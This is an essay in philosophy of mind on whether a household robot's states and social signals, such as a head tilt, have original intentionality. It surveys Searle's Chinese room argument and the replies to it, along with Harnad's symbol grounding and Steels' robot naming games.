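# Original intentionality in artificial agents and what their social signals show about understanding

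## What does it mean for a machine's signals to have meaning of their own?

A state has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, as a person's thought about rain seems to be. A road sign is also about the bend ahead, but only because of the people who put it up and the drivers who read it. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the states of a computer or a robot are more like the thought or the sign. The debate bears on how to interpret machines that behave as if they were paying attention or following what someone tells them.

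In the example used throughout, a person asks a household robot whether it is raining. The robot tilts its head, pauses, and answers yes. The person takes it to be briefly puzzled, or thinking. The person could be wrong in two ways. There may be nothing inside the robot that is about rain or the question, except in the way a road sign is about a bend. Or the robot may have thoughts of some kind that have nothing to do with the tilt.

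### Aboutness and intending

Dennett and Haugeland (1987) write in *Intentionality* that "intentionality is aboutness". A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word goes back to medieval philosophers and to a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and Franz Brentano revived it in 1874. He held that every mental phenomenon has an object (in desire one desires something, in judgement one affirms or denies something) and that no physical phenomenon has one. Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality* that Brentano's claim is substantive and could be false. Names, maps and fuel gauges are all about things, but none of them is a mental state.

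Aboutness differs from ordinary relations because a person can want a two-ton diamond that does not exist, but cannot sit on a chair that does not exist. Aboutness also depends on how the person thinks of the object. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, if Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can hope that Jones will marry into the family without hoping for a strangler as a brother-in-law. Pointing is an ordinary relation, so pointing a robot's cameras at a cup does not by itself give the robot a state that is about the cup, any more than pointing a garden hose at the cup gives the hose one.

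Intentionality here means being about something. It is easy to confuse with intending, because in everyday English an intentional act is one done on purpose. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, distinguishes the two uses at the start. An intention is one of many kinds of mental state that are about something, and Speaks finds it no more central to intentionality than a belief or a judgement. For example, a woman who notices that it is raining has a state with intentionality but need not intend anything. The question of whether the robot's head tilt has intentionality is therefore whether the tilt is about anything, which is separate from whether the robot did it on purpose.

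### Original, derived and as-if

The woman's thought that it is raining can be about rain without anyone reading it or agreeing on a convention for it. If that is right, the thought has original intentionality, which Speaks defines as intentionality that other intentional phenomena do not explain. Some philosophers, most prominently Daniel Dennett, reject the whole category.

The word "rain" is also about rain, but a different sound would have done as well. Its intentionality is derived from the thoughts people use it to express. Chisholm, in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, illustrates the general principle with the German word "Pferd", which refers to horses in so far as people use it to express thoughts about horses. Speaks describes a well-known attempt, begun by Paul Grice, to explain how words get their meaning from minds. On this account, what a speaker means by an utterance depends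 on the belief the speaker wants to produce in the listener by getting the listener to recognise that aim. What a word means in a community then depends on what its speakers mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics reply that people also use language in private thought, and that they often communicate without any such elaborate aim. The view that language somehow gets its meaning from minds is more widely accepted than this account of how it does so.

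Derived meaning is real meaning. It can be complicated, and a machine can carry a great deal of it. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes an encyclopedia loaded into a computer with a program that answers typed questions. A naive user might think there was somebody there. On the view Dennett is describing, which he goes on to attack, the system is still a tool, and its answers are about Napoleon or the tides only because of the practices of the people who built it and use it. The robot's "yes" is an English word, so it has at least derived intentionality.

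When people say that a thermostat "thinks it is cold", they are speaking as though it had a belief, because that is shorter than describing a metal strip and a switch. They need not be giving the device a meaning. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes the same observation about an automatic door that "knows when to open", and John Searle later called this as-if intentionality. Searle argues that people naturally describe tools in terms borrowed from their users because tools extend human purposes.

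Derived and as-if intentionality are often treated as the same thing. Murphy (2014), for example, quotes Searle's remarks about thermostats and carburettors and classes the meaning of words with them as "extrinsic or as-if". But the word "rain" literally means rain, whereas on Searle's view a thermostat does not literally think anything. A thermostat can illustrate both kinds of intentionality. The number on its dial has derived intentionality because it means eighteen degrees by convention, while the remark that the thermostat feels the cold is a figure of speech that attributes only as-if intentionality.

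John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that a thermostat can't have real beliefs, which can be true or false and can be held strongly or weakly, nervously or dogmatically. He also argued that if thermostats have beliefs, so do telephones and light switches, and a science of the mind can no longer distinguish things with minds from things without them. The second argument is better, but it only counts against theories that attribute beliefs to machines as simple as thermostats, and leaves open whether a much more elaborate machine could have them.

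In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) also argued that an artefact's states can rarely be read in several ways, contrary to the common philosophical claim that they can and that their meaning must therefore lie with the reader. A cryptogram of reasonable length almost never has two sensible solutions, and he thought a reasonably elaborate robot would likewise admit only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals. This shows that interpretation need not be arbitrary, but not that the meaning is the robot's own, since the message in a cryptogram with only one solution still comes from whoever enciphered it.

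"Derived" is itself ambiguous, and Steven Horst gives the ambiguity a separate section in *Symbols, Computation* (2012). The term can mean that a state gets its meaning from someone else's meaning, as the word "rain" does, or only that somebody caused the state to exist. Parents and teachers cause a child to have thoughts about rain, but nobody concludes that those thoughts get their meaning from the teacher. So the fact that engineers built the robot doesn't determine whether its states have meaning of their own. That depends on whether the states would still be about anything if people stopped interpreting and using them.

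### Where the terms come from

The idea predates the terms now used for it. According to Allen, Dennett was already arguing in 1969 that computers have only derived intentionality. In 1980 Searle wrote that the intentionality computers appear to have lies "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them. His reply to critics in the same journal issue was titled "Intrinsic Intentionality", and he has continued to use "intrinsic" for what others call "original".

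John Haugeland seems to have coined the term "original intentionality". In *Semantic Engines*, Haugeland (1981) writes of "what we might call original intentionality", which suggests he was proposing a name, and contrasts it with the intentionality of smoke signals and writing, which is "essentially borrowed, hence derivative". By the autumn of 1985 the vocabulary was common among philosophers. Dennett recalls Jerry Fodor saying in discussion then that Searle was right that artefacts have no intrinsic or original intentionality, only derived. Dennett circulated a draft about this disagreement in 1986, and McCarthy read it. In his letter, from a file dated 24 December of that year, McCarthy says the phrase "derived intentionality" is new to him and asks who originated it. Haugeland had used the adjective "derivative" five years earlier, but no one has as clear a claim to "derived intentionality"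 as Haugeland has to "original".

"Original" and "intrinsic" are both used for underived intentionality, but they may not be quite equivalent. "Intrinsic" suggests that a state has its meaning regardless of its surroundings. Haugeland supposed that original intentionality must depend on a system's structure and dispositions relative to its environment. A state's meaning could then depend on its relation to the world without depending on an interpreter. "Original" is the safer word because it rules out only dependence on an interpreter.

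### Three things people call understanding

When someone says that the robot understood the question, they may be making any of three claims.

When people say that a machine understands the question "Is it raining?", they may mean that it is competent, in that it answers correctly however the question is phrased and fetches an umbrella when the answer is yes. They may mean that it has states that represent the subject, so that something in it is about rain and about what the person wanted to know. Or they may mean that it consciously experiences grasping something, as a person does when an obscure sentence suddenly becomes clear.

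Competence, intentionality and the experience of understanding can occur separately in ordinary life. A desk adding machine calculates well but, according to Searle, has no intentionality. A man in dreamless sleep still believes that rain is wet, without any experience of grasping it. A student can leave a lecture feeling strongly that they followed it and then fail every exercise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, most philosophers accordingly treat intentionality and consciousness as separate problems, and would say that solving one would not automatically solve the other.

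Disputes about machines often depend on a shift from one sense of "understanding" to another. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees (he understands English well, French less well and German still less) but insists that a programmed computer has none. That would be absurd as a claim about competence, but Searle says in a note that he means the possession of mental states. Haugeland calls a family of such objections the "hollow shell" strategy. On these objections, however well a machine acts as if it understands, it does not really understand because it lacks some further thing X. Such a machine is compared to a drink made from coal tar, which would not be wine no matter what it tasted like. Haugeland lists consciousness and original intentionality as candidates for X, and adds caring, on the idea that nobody really means something unless it matters to them.

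Haugeland doubts that the objection works for original intentionality. A book pays no attention to what is printed in it, but a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them when challenged and revise them in the face of counter-evidence, which would suggest that the opinions were its own. This argument has force because the robot's behaviours fit together over time. It does not extend to a single gesture, which a designer can add to a machine without the rest of that behaviour.

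### The signal and the state

Social signals are behaviours, such as a nod, a smile, a shift of gaze or a tilt of the head, that others read as showing attention, feeling or understanding. A robot can produce them, because the definition depends on how others read the behaviour and not on what lies behind it. Its designers may even give the head tilt a settled meaning, such as "please wait", much as an hourglass on a screen has one. Nobody disputes that this meaning is derived from the designers. A person who takes the tilt to show that the robot is puzzled is making the further claim that the robot itself has a state that the tilt expresses.

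Searle says that if a robot looked and behaved enough like people, they would suppose that it had "mental states like ours that cause and are expressed by its behavior". This supposition raises two separate questions: does the machine have states with meaning of their own, and does a given behaviour come from those states and reflect them?

Suppose the robot does have thoughts about rain and about the person's question, but its designers made the head tilt a separate routine that runs whenever the microphone picks up a rising pitch. The robot tilts its head at "Is it raining?" and also at a squeaking door. Its thoughts have meaning of their own, but the tilt reflects none of it. People's signals can also be unconnected to their thoughts. A man who nods along to a telephone call while reading the newspaper has plenty of thoughts, but an onlooker can't learn anything about them from his nods.

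Now suppose the reverse, that nothing in the robot has original intentionality. Its speech recogniser computes a score for how well the best transcription fits the sound, and the neck motor tilts the head when the score falls below a threshold, as it does when someone mumbles. The tilt now depends on an internal state that plays a part in how the robot deals with what it was asked. That state counts as uncertainty about the words only because engineers use it that way. Since no behaviour can reflect original meaning where there is none, a more neutral question about the signal is whether it depends on the states the machine uses to deal with what it was asked, whatever sort of meaning those states have. Here it does, even though the states have no original meaning. A person who takes the tilt to mean that the robot may not have caught the words will usually be right, but it would be wrong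 to read it as felt bewilderment.

In *Concluding Remarks*, a defence of Searle, Whitmer imagines opening up somebody who behaves like everyone else and finding sand inside, with extraterrestrials controlling the body from a distance. A human operator could control a robot in the same way. The operator hears a question through the robot's microphone, is unsure what the person said, and presses the key for a head tilt. The tilt shows real puzzlement, but the operator is the one who is puzzled, not the robot.

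Whitmer concludes that no test of outward behaviour could expose the sandbag, and that one has to look inside. This is sound advice for finding the cause of the tilt, and often practical, since an engineer can read the code, or alter the recogniser's score and watch the neck. But inspection alone will not show whether the score means anything to the robot, because the engineer also needs a theory of what gives a state its meaning. Searle's Chinese room argument uses the example of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules, to argue that running a program can never be enough to give a state meaning.

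## Does the Chinese room argument show that a programmed robot understands nothing?

### The man in the room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants.

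Some researchers believed that such a program literally understood the story and explained how people understand stories. Searle called this position strong AI, the claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He had no objection to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. Schank used "understand" in a narrower sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he explained in 1978 that his program understood a story if it could link its events into a chain, and by 2015 he held that no computer understands what people tell it. Searle accepted that Schank might not hold the view under attack, but thought the objection would apply to any program.

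Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room while people outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing. They also give him rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another, and for handing back certain symbols in response to the last batch. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules a program. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To the people outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese. With the Chinese, he has done everything that a computer running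 the program does, so he concludes that the computer does not understand the stories either.

Other writers had imagined people working as computers before Searle did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions for playing chess that somebody could follow without knowing the game. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In Searle's version a single operator runs the whole program, so one can ask him whether he understands Chinese, and he can compare it with English, which he does understand. Searle's story assumes a program that converses like a native speaker. Robert Damper dismissed that assumption as science fiction in 2001,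 but language models now converse fluently in Chinese.

### The narrow argument and the wider one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the narrow argument, the one based directly on the room, in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
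3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows only if Searle is the whole system that runs the program. If he is only one part of it, the system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Most critics have attacked the argument on this point.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, also gives a wider argument about syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them) and semantics (what symbols are about). Programs are formal, which means their rules deal only with syntax. Human minds have contents; a thought can be about an election, for example. Syntax neither amounts to semantics nor is sufficient for it. Searle concludes that programs neither amount to minds nor are sufficient for them.

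Searle uses the room to support the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. But he also says that at one level this premise is true by definition, and later in the same article he calls it a logical truth. If so, the room only illustrates the premise, and faults in the thought experiment would not weaken it. However, the premise is true by definition only in the weak sense that rules that mention only the shapes of symbols do not mention their meanings. The symbols may still have meanings, just as a banknote may still buy something even though a description of its size and colour does not mention what it will buy. Searle needs the stronger claim that no running machine gets meaning by virtue of following formal rules, and he needs the room to support that claim.

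David Chalmers raised a related objection through a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to draw a conclusion about the baking from a fact about the written recipe. Similarly, a program that isn't running cannot add, but a computer running it is a physical device whose states cause one another.

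Searle accepts that hardware has causal powers (his own computers hum and give off heat), but says that a believer in strong AI cannot appeal to them, because on that view the hardware does not matter as long as it runs the program. He could also point out that a baker who followed the recipe with sawdust would not get a cake, because crumbliness depends on the ingredients as well as the steps. Chalmers holds that a simulation of a thing is a thing of that kind whenever the kind depends only on how the parts are organised. He and Searle disagree about whether minds depend only on organisation, and the wider argument does not settle it.

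Searle has a further argument that symbols in the room have no meaning of their own. He imagines getting bored and treating them as chess moves while somebody looking through the window reads them as stock market predictions, and he asks which of these meanings the system is supposed to be producing. McCarthy's point about cryptograms makes this harder to imagine than it sounds, since a long Chinese conversation would come out as a sensible game of chess only under a code contrived for the purpose. Searle later claimed that even the molecules in a wall run a word processor under some interpretation. Ned Block, Chalmers and Haugeland replied that a computer has to do more than match a pattern once, because it must also be true that different input would have led it through different steps. This requirement rules out the wall, but it does not show that the symbols in a real computer are about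 anything.

### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the man is part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that the man could in principle memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not know the Chinese word for a hamburger.

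Even if the man in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, it does not follow that nothing in him does. Jack Copeland points out that when people catch a cricket ball, modules in their brains solve tensor equations, though most cricketers could not solve one if asked. McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares the man to Mr. Hyde and the Chinese conversation he works out in his head to Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, provided that other conditions for understanding are met.

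Searle had anticipated the idea of two subsystems in one head, and thought they were very different. The English one knows that the stories are about restaurants, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows while he shuffles the symbols, and the dispute is over whether the process he carries out has any knowledge besides his. Searle also argues that if running a program were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand too, because at some level of description it processes information. A defender of the systems reply can consistently exclude the stomach because it can't answer questions about restaurants.

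Margaret Boden thinks it is a category mistake to look for understanding in the man. Brains enable people to understand English and see bean sprouts, but do neither themselves. When Searle imagines himself working inside a robot's head, he is playing the part of its brain, so asking what he understands is like asking what a brain understands. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Boden's Reply* also describes her "English reply", which locates some intentionality in the room itself. The man does understand his English rules, and Boden holds that a program has some minimal semantics because it can make a machine do things. Even if she is right, this would be an understanding of instructions, not of things like hamburgers.

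Dennett accused Searle of a category mistake in a 1982 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. Searle had compared "I understand English, my brain doesn't" to "I digest pizza, my stomach doesn't". Dennett replied that the comparison depends on the verb, since the stomach digests a pizza but no part of a person enjoys one. Searle accepted that a whole can have properties that its parts lack, but said his objection was that neither the man nor the system has any way to attach meaning to the symbols.

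This is a better answer than the one about memorising the rules, but it repeats the premise about syntax and semantics that Searle was using the room to support. He also complains that defenders of the systems reply beg the question when they insist, without argument, that the system must understand. They would be if they were trying to prove strong AI, but to block his argument they only have to show that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule out understanding in the system.

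### A mind other than the man's

David Cole and Tim Maudlin defend a version of this reply that doesn't require the room itself to understand. On this virtual mind reply, running a program might create a new mind distinct from both the operator and the hardware, much as one games console can run a clever character and a stupid one at the same time. In Cole's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give Searle's height or breakfast, because his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. Suppose the program also answers questions in Korean, using a different set of memories, and the Korean speaker denies knowing any Chinese. There would then appear to be two minds, and neither could be that of the one man running the program.

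Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so there is no use in asking Searle whether he understands. Maudlin says that Searle has never adequately answered this.

Opponents find the extra mind hard to believe in. Roger Penrose imagines a room the size of India whose inhabitants do the processing, and thinks it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany their work without affecting anyone's consciousness. Cole, by contrast, supposes that each of his own neurons is conscious but none knows English. He says they would find it just as implausible that together they produced somebody who did. Intuitions about what many parts can add up to are unreliable in both directions. This is a bigger problem for Searle because, to block his refutation, his critics only need to show that such a mind is possible.

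### Cameras and motors

Other critics agree that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but propose putting it in a robot with cameras, arms and legs, so that it could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle replies that this already concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he does not know this and is still only matching shapes. Inside the household robot, he would look up the symbols that arrived from the microphone and cameras, then hand back one string that tilted the head and another that made the loudspeaker say yes. He would not know that anyone had asked about rain or that there was a head.

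Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle was right about programs but wrong about robots. Fodor argued that a robot might have beliefs if it had the right causal connections to the world, and that a connection running through a man in its head is the wrong kind. In his view, Searle had found one connection that failed and inferred that all of them would. This exposes a real gap in Searle's argument, because in an ordinary robot the camera's signal changes the computer's states directly, without passing through a person who doesn't understand it. But Fodor still needs to explain why the man should break the connection. When a clerk relays a telegram in a language he cannot read, the telegram is still about what the sender saw. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones.

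In 1991 he went further and argued that the man is not running the program at all, because in a real computer each symbol causes the next step with nobody in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. The argument implies that nobody who carried out Turing's chess instructions by hand was running Turing's program, which is hard to accept.

### Simulating the brain

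Suppose instead that the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle finds this an odd proposal from believers in strong AI, because much of strong AI's appeal was that it could explain the mind without explaining the brain. In his reply, the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes produce the correct Chinese answers, but according to Searle neither the man nor the pipes understand them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he can no longer argue from his own ignorance of Chinese, because any understanding would belong to the whole system. He is relying instead on the intuition that waterworks do not understand things.

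Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. A hand-held magnet moves far too slowly to produce light that people can see. Searle replies that physicists could investigate what electromagnetic radiation causes, whereas there is nothing left to discover about noughts and ones, whose only power is to bring about the next step in the program. He allows that a big enough hall of people, acting as the nodes of a network, might have mental features, as whole brains do, but denies that the computation would be what gave it them.

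Zenon Pylyshyn challenges this position with a thought experiment. He imagines replacing the cells of someone's brain with chips, a few at a time, each with the same input and output as the cell it replaces. The person would very probably keep talking exactly as before. Pylyshyn says that, on Searle's view, the person would eventually stop meaning anything by what they said. It is hard to say at which chip this would happen, or how the person or anyone else could notice.

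### Other minds

One objection is that people judge whether others understand Chinese by how they behave, so it seems inconsistent to refuse the same judgement to a computer that behaves just as well. Searle replies that he is discussing what he attributes to other people when he says they have minds, not how he knows that they have them. He argues that what he attributes cannot be just computation and its output, since these can occur without the mental state.

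That would be a fair answer if the room had already shown that they can. It also does not address the question of evidence, which matters to anyone dealing with a machine whose inner workings they have not seen. Searle discusses the value of behaviour as evidence in his answer to another reply.

### The robot as a mechanical dummy

The combination reply puts the earlier proposals together. A robot has a brain-shaped computer in its skull, programmed to simulate all the synapses of a human brain, and behaves indistinguishably from a person. According to the reply, anyone would surely have to ascribe intentionality to the robot as a whole.

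Searle agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to accept that the robot had intentionality, as long as nobody knew anything more about it. He says the synapses are irrelevant, because the robot's appearance and behaviour would be enough for people to accept this without knowing beforehand what sort of computer was inside.

He thinks they would change their minds if they learned how the robot worked. Suppose they find that a man inside it receives uninterpreted symbols from its sensors, looks them up in a set of rules, and sends other uninterpreted symbols to its motors. The man does not see what is in front of the robot's eyes, intend to move its arm, or understand anything people say to it. They would then regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". They would no longer have any reason to suppose that it had a mind, because they could explain everything it did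 without supposing so.

Searle contrasts the robot with apes, monkeys and dogs. He argues that people ascribe mental states to these animals because they cannot otherwise make sense of the animals' behaviour, and because they can see that the animals are made of similar stuff to people, with eyes, a nose and skin. People would ascribe mental states to the robot too, until they learned that a formal program produced its behaviour and that the physical properties of its materials made no difference.

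Discovering a mechanism can remove the reason for ascribing a mind to something, as when someone finds the ventriloquist behind a talking puppet. Suppose a toy says "I missed you" whenever its owner comes home, and the owner finds a recording wired to a switch in the door. The toy seemed to be responding to its owner's return, but it would say the same thing to anyone who opened the door.

But finding a mechanism does not always have this effect. If physiologists could trace each movement of a woman's tongue, as she says that it is raining, back through her nerves to the light that entered her eyes, they would have explained what she did without mentioning a belief. We would conclude that they had learned something about how beliefs work, not that she had none. Ray Kurzweil replies to Searle in a similar way. He argues that a brain works by altering concentrations of neurotransmitters, which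 are meaningless in themselves, so by Searle's reasoning brains do not understand anything either.

Searle cannot answer that fully explaining the robot in terms of its parts rules out a mind, because he thinks brains can be explained that way and still have minds. In The New York Review of Books he compares mental states to the liquidity of water, which results from the behaviour of molecules but is still a real feature of the water. His reason for calling the robot a dummy must therefore be the kind of mechanism people find in it, which he specifies is a formal program. But finding a formal program counts against a mind only if such programs cannot produce one, which is what he was originally trying to prove, so the dummy example adds no support for that claim. People who already accept the Chinese room argument will conclude from the program that the robot has no mind, while those who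 accept the systems reply will think they have discovered how its mind works.

The man inside makes the example more persuasive than it ought to be because he looks like a ventriloquist. But a ventriloquist understands the questions and decides what the puppet will say, and Searle's man does neither. If the robot says in Chinese that it prefers tea to coffee, nothing the man thinks explains why it says tea. The program and the input the robot has received so far explain the answer, and the man's role is closer to that of a nerve, which passes on signals without understanding them.

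Searle's point about similar stuff is more defensible. People know from their own case that a human brain goes with understanding, and a dog's brain resembles a human one, so they have grounds besides its behaviour for thinking that a dog has a mind. When they discover that the robot's skull contains a computer, they learn that these extra grounds are missing, so they should be less sure about the robot than about the dog. They still have some reason to think the robot has a mind, because the behaviour that Searle called irresistible evidence remains. Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that humans can think.

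Dennett raised a harder problem in the same exchange. He reported that Searle had admitted in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could duplicate all the brain's "control powers", and so could run a human body in everything it does, including what it says about its own feelings. Dennett asked what the brain's remaining powers could be, and where their physical effects would show up if not in behaviour. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed on quite different internal principles. The two men disagree about whether understanding is like the pulling, which both engines really do, or like the steam, which only one has. Evolution raises a similar puzzle. Natural selection favours animals for what they do, so if a creature without understanding could do all the same things, selection could not have favoured understanding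 as such. Searle could say that understanding is the means by which animal brains came to produce the behaviour, as steam was the means in early locomotives.

It would be more sensible to judge a household robot by how its program works than by the mere fact that it was programmed. Searle's rule relies on that fact alone, so nothing the robot did could ever give owners who know it was programmed a reason to think it had a mind. If the code tilts the robot's head at any rising pitch, an owner who reads it learns that the tilt has nothing to do with puzzlement. If the answer "yes" depends on a state that registers rain on the window, and the same state makes the robot fetch an umbrella and warn people who are going out, the owner has found something that functions partly as a belief does. Whether that state is about rain in its own right would still be open, but the existence of a program would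 not rule that out.

### The brain's causal powers

Searle thinks that brains cause minds through their particular biology. He expects intentionality to depend on biochemistry as much as photosynthesis or milk production does. He gives the example of thirst, some kinds of which result from the peptide angiotensin II acting on neurons in the hypothalamus. He sees no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched. In his view, anything else that produced a mind would need causal powers equal to those of the brain, but it could work differently. He compares it to an electric engine, which can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine if its power output is at least as great.

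Searle does not say which of the brain's many properties produce intentionality, so nobody can check a machine for an equivalent in the way that engineers can measure an engine's power output. Boden thinks that what matters about the brain's chemistry is the information it carries, in which case a computer might qualify. Searle's comparison with rainstorms is not decisive either. A simulated storm wets nothing, but as Dennett remarks, a computer that runs an oil refinery really controls it rather than simulating control. Searle would have to show that understanding is more like getting wet than like controlling a refinery, but he assumes this in his biological examples.

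The argument's soundness is disputed. Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, finds that researchers in artificial intelligence generally believe it is wrong but still debate exactly why. If it is sound, it shows only that nothing could think solely because it runs a certain program. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and that people could build one that does. He says that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like a human one would think, that other chemical principles might also work, and that for all anyone knows silicon chips or vacuum tubes could. When critics say that engineers will one day build devices with whatever causal processes thinking requires, he replies that he has no objection, but that they are no longer defending strong AI.

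The Chinese room argument does not show that a programmed robot understands nothing. To reach that conclusion, Searle has to assume that the machine has nothing relevant besides its program. This is plausible for Schank's computer, which received stories as text and printed its answers, but a robot also has a body, sensors and a history of dealing with the things around it. Searle dismisses these because he thinks they only give the program more symbols. Fodor disputed this claim.

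## Could a body, senses and learning give a robot meaning of its own?

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a machine could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, and the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Cryptologists have deciphered lost scripts, but they already had a language and knew what sort of thing people write about. A program that only manipulates symbols starts with neither. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches the problem in much this form, treating text by itself as ungrounded and locating the meaning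 of many words in people's experience of the world.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) defines a grounded symbol as one whose meaning doesn't depend on outside interpreters. Grounding in this sense is the same as original intentionality. But Harnad's grounding problem concerns only systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, while Searle's argument covers every program, including neural networks. Harnad also thought his problem could be solved.

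Fodor and others had said that symbols get their meaning when a system connects them to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this treated the hardest part as a minor addition, and that simply plugging in a camera would not solve the problem. To connect the symbol "horse" to horses, a system has to pick out horses at any distance and from any side, and tell them from mules and donkeys. He thought that explaining how anything does this was nearly the same task as explaining cognition.

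### From horses to "zebra"

Harnad's proposal starts from people's ability to discriminate and to identify. To discriminate is to judge whether two things look the same and how different they are. To identify is to give the same name to every member of a category. Someone who has never heard of horses can discriminate between two of them but cannot identify either as a horse.

A horse casts a pattern of light on the retina, or on a camera's sensor, and the system keeps an analogue copy of the pattern, which Harnad calls an icon. The system can tell two inputs apart by laying one icon over another and measuring the mismatch. But icons are no use for identifying what something is, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The icon of a horse seen from behind may be closer to a mule's icon than to that of another horse seen from the front.

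To identify a horse, the system needs a category detector, which picks out the features of the projection that distinguish horses from anything the system might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn most such detectors by sorting icons, receiving feedback about the right name, and adjusting the weight it gives to each feature. The system then attaches an arbitrary name, "horse", to the detector's output.

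According to Harnad, names gain meaning only once they can combine by rules into descriptions. Before that, an icon of a horse no more means a horse than a camera image does, and a list of names that the system produces in front of the right objects is only "an inert taxonomy". A system with detectors for horses and for stripes can store "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes" together, and could then recognise the first zebra it saw. "Zebra" gets its grounding from the two simpler names, and most of the vocabulary can be grounded in the same way, with the help of a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

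An ordinary computer processes a symbol using rules that respond only to its shape. In Harnad's system, the detectors also constrain how the symbol is used. Searle's bored operator could treat his Chinese symbols as chess moves, but it would be much harder to treat "horse" that way in a robot that produces the symbol when a horse walks past and uses it to find the stable.

Harnad proposed a behavioural test. The system should be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, and eventually match a person in both conversation and handling objects. In *Language Writ Large* (2024) he calls this robotic test T3, to distinguish it from T2, Turing's original test of conversation alone. He admitted in 1990 that passing would not guarantee that the system had "subjective meaning", but thought this was as close as anyone could hope to get.

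### Robots that invent their own words

Luc Steels, who ran language experiments with robots in Brussels and Paris, thinks his group has met Harnad's challenge. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) does not accept that every robot that connects words with things has met it. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could follow an instruction to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But its designers had worked out which sensor readings should correspond to "big" and "pyramid" and programmed those connections. Later robots learned such connections from examples, but people chose the examples and took the words from an existing human language. Steels concludes that in both cases the semantics came from people.

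In his colour guessing game, two robots walk up to a table of coloured samples. One of them, the speaker, picks a sample and looks for a colour category that covers it and none of the other samples. If it has none, it creates one around a prototype, a typical value for the category, and later adjusts the boundaries. It then says its word for the category or, if it has no word, invents one from random syllables, such as "wabado". The hearer looks up the word in its own vocabulary and points to the sample that fits. If it points to the right one, both robots strengthen the association they used and weaken competing ones. If it points to the wrong one, they weaken the association they used, and the hearer can use the correction to guess what a new word means.

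The agents began with no categories or words. A population of 20 developed a shared vocabulary and succeeded in almost every game. Their categories depended on the colours they encountered, so when the table held only blue samples, they learned to make fine distinctions among blues. This is an advance on Shakey, because nobody had decided beforehand which colours the robots should tell apart.

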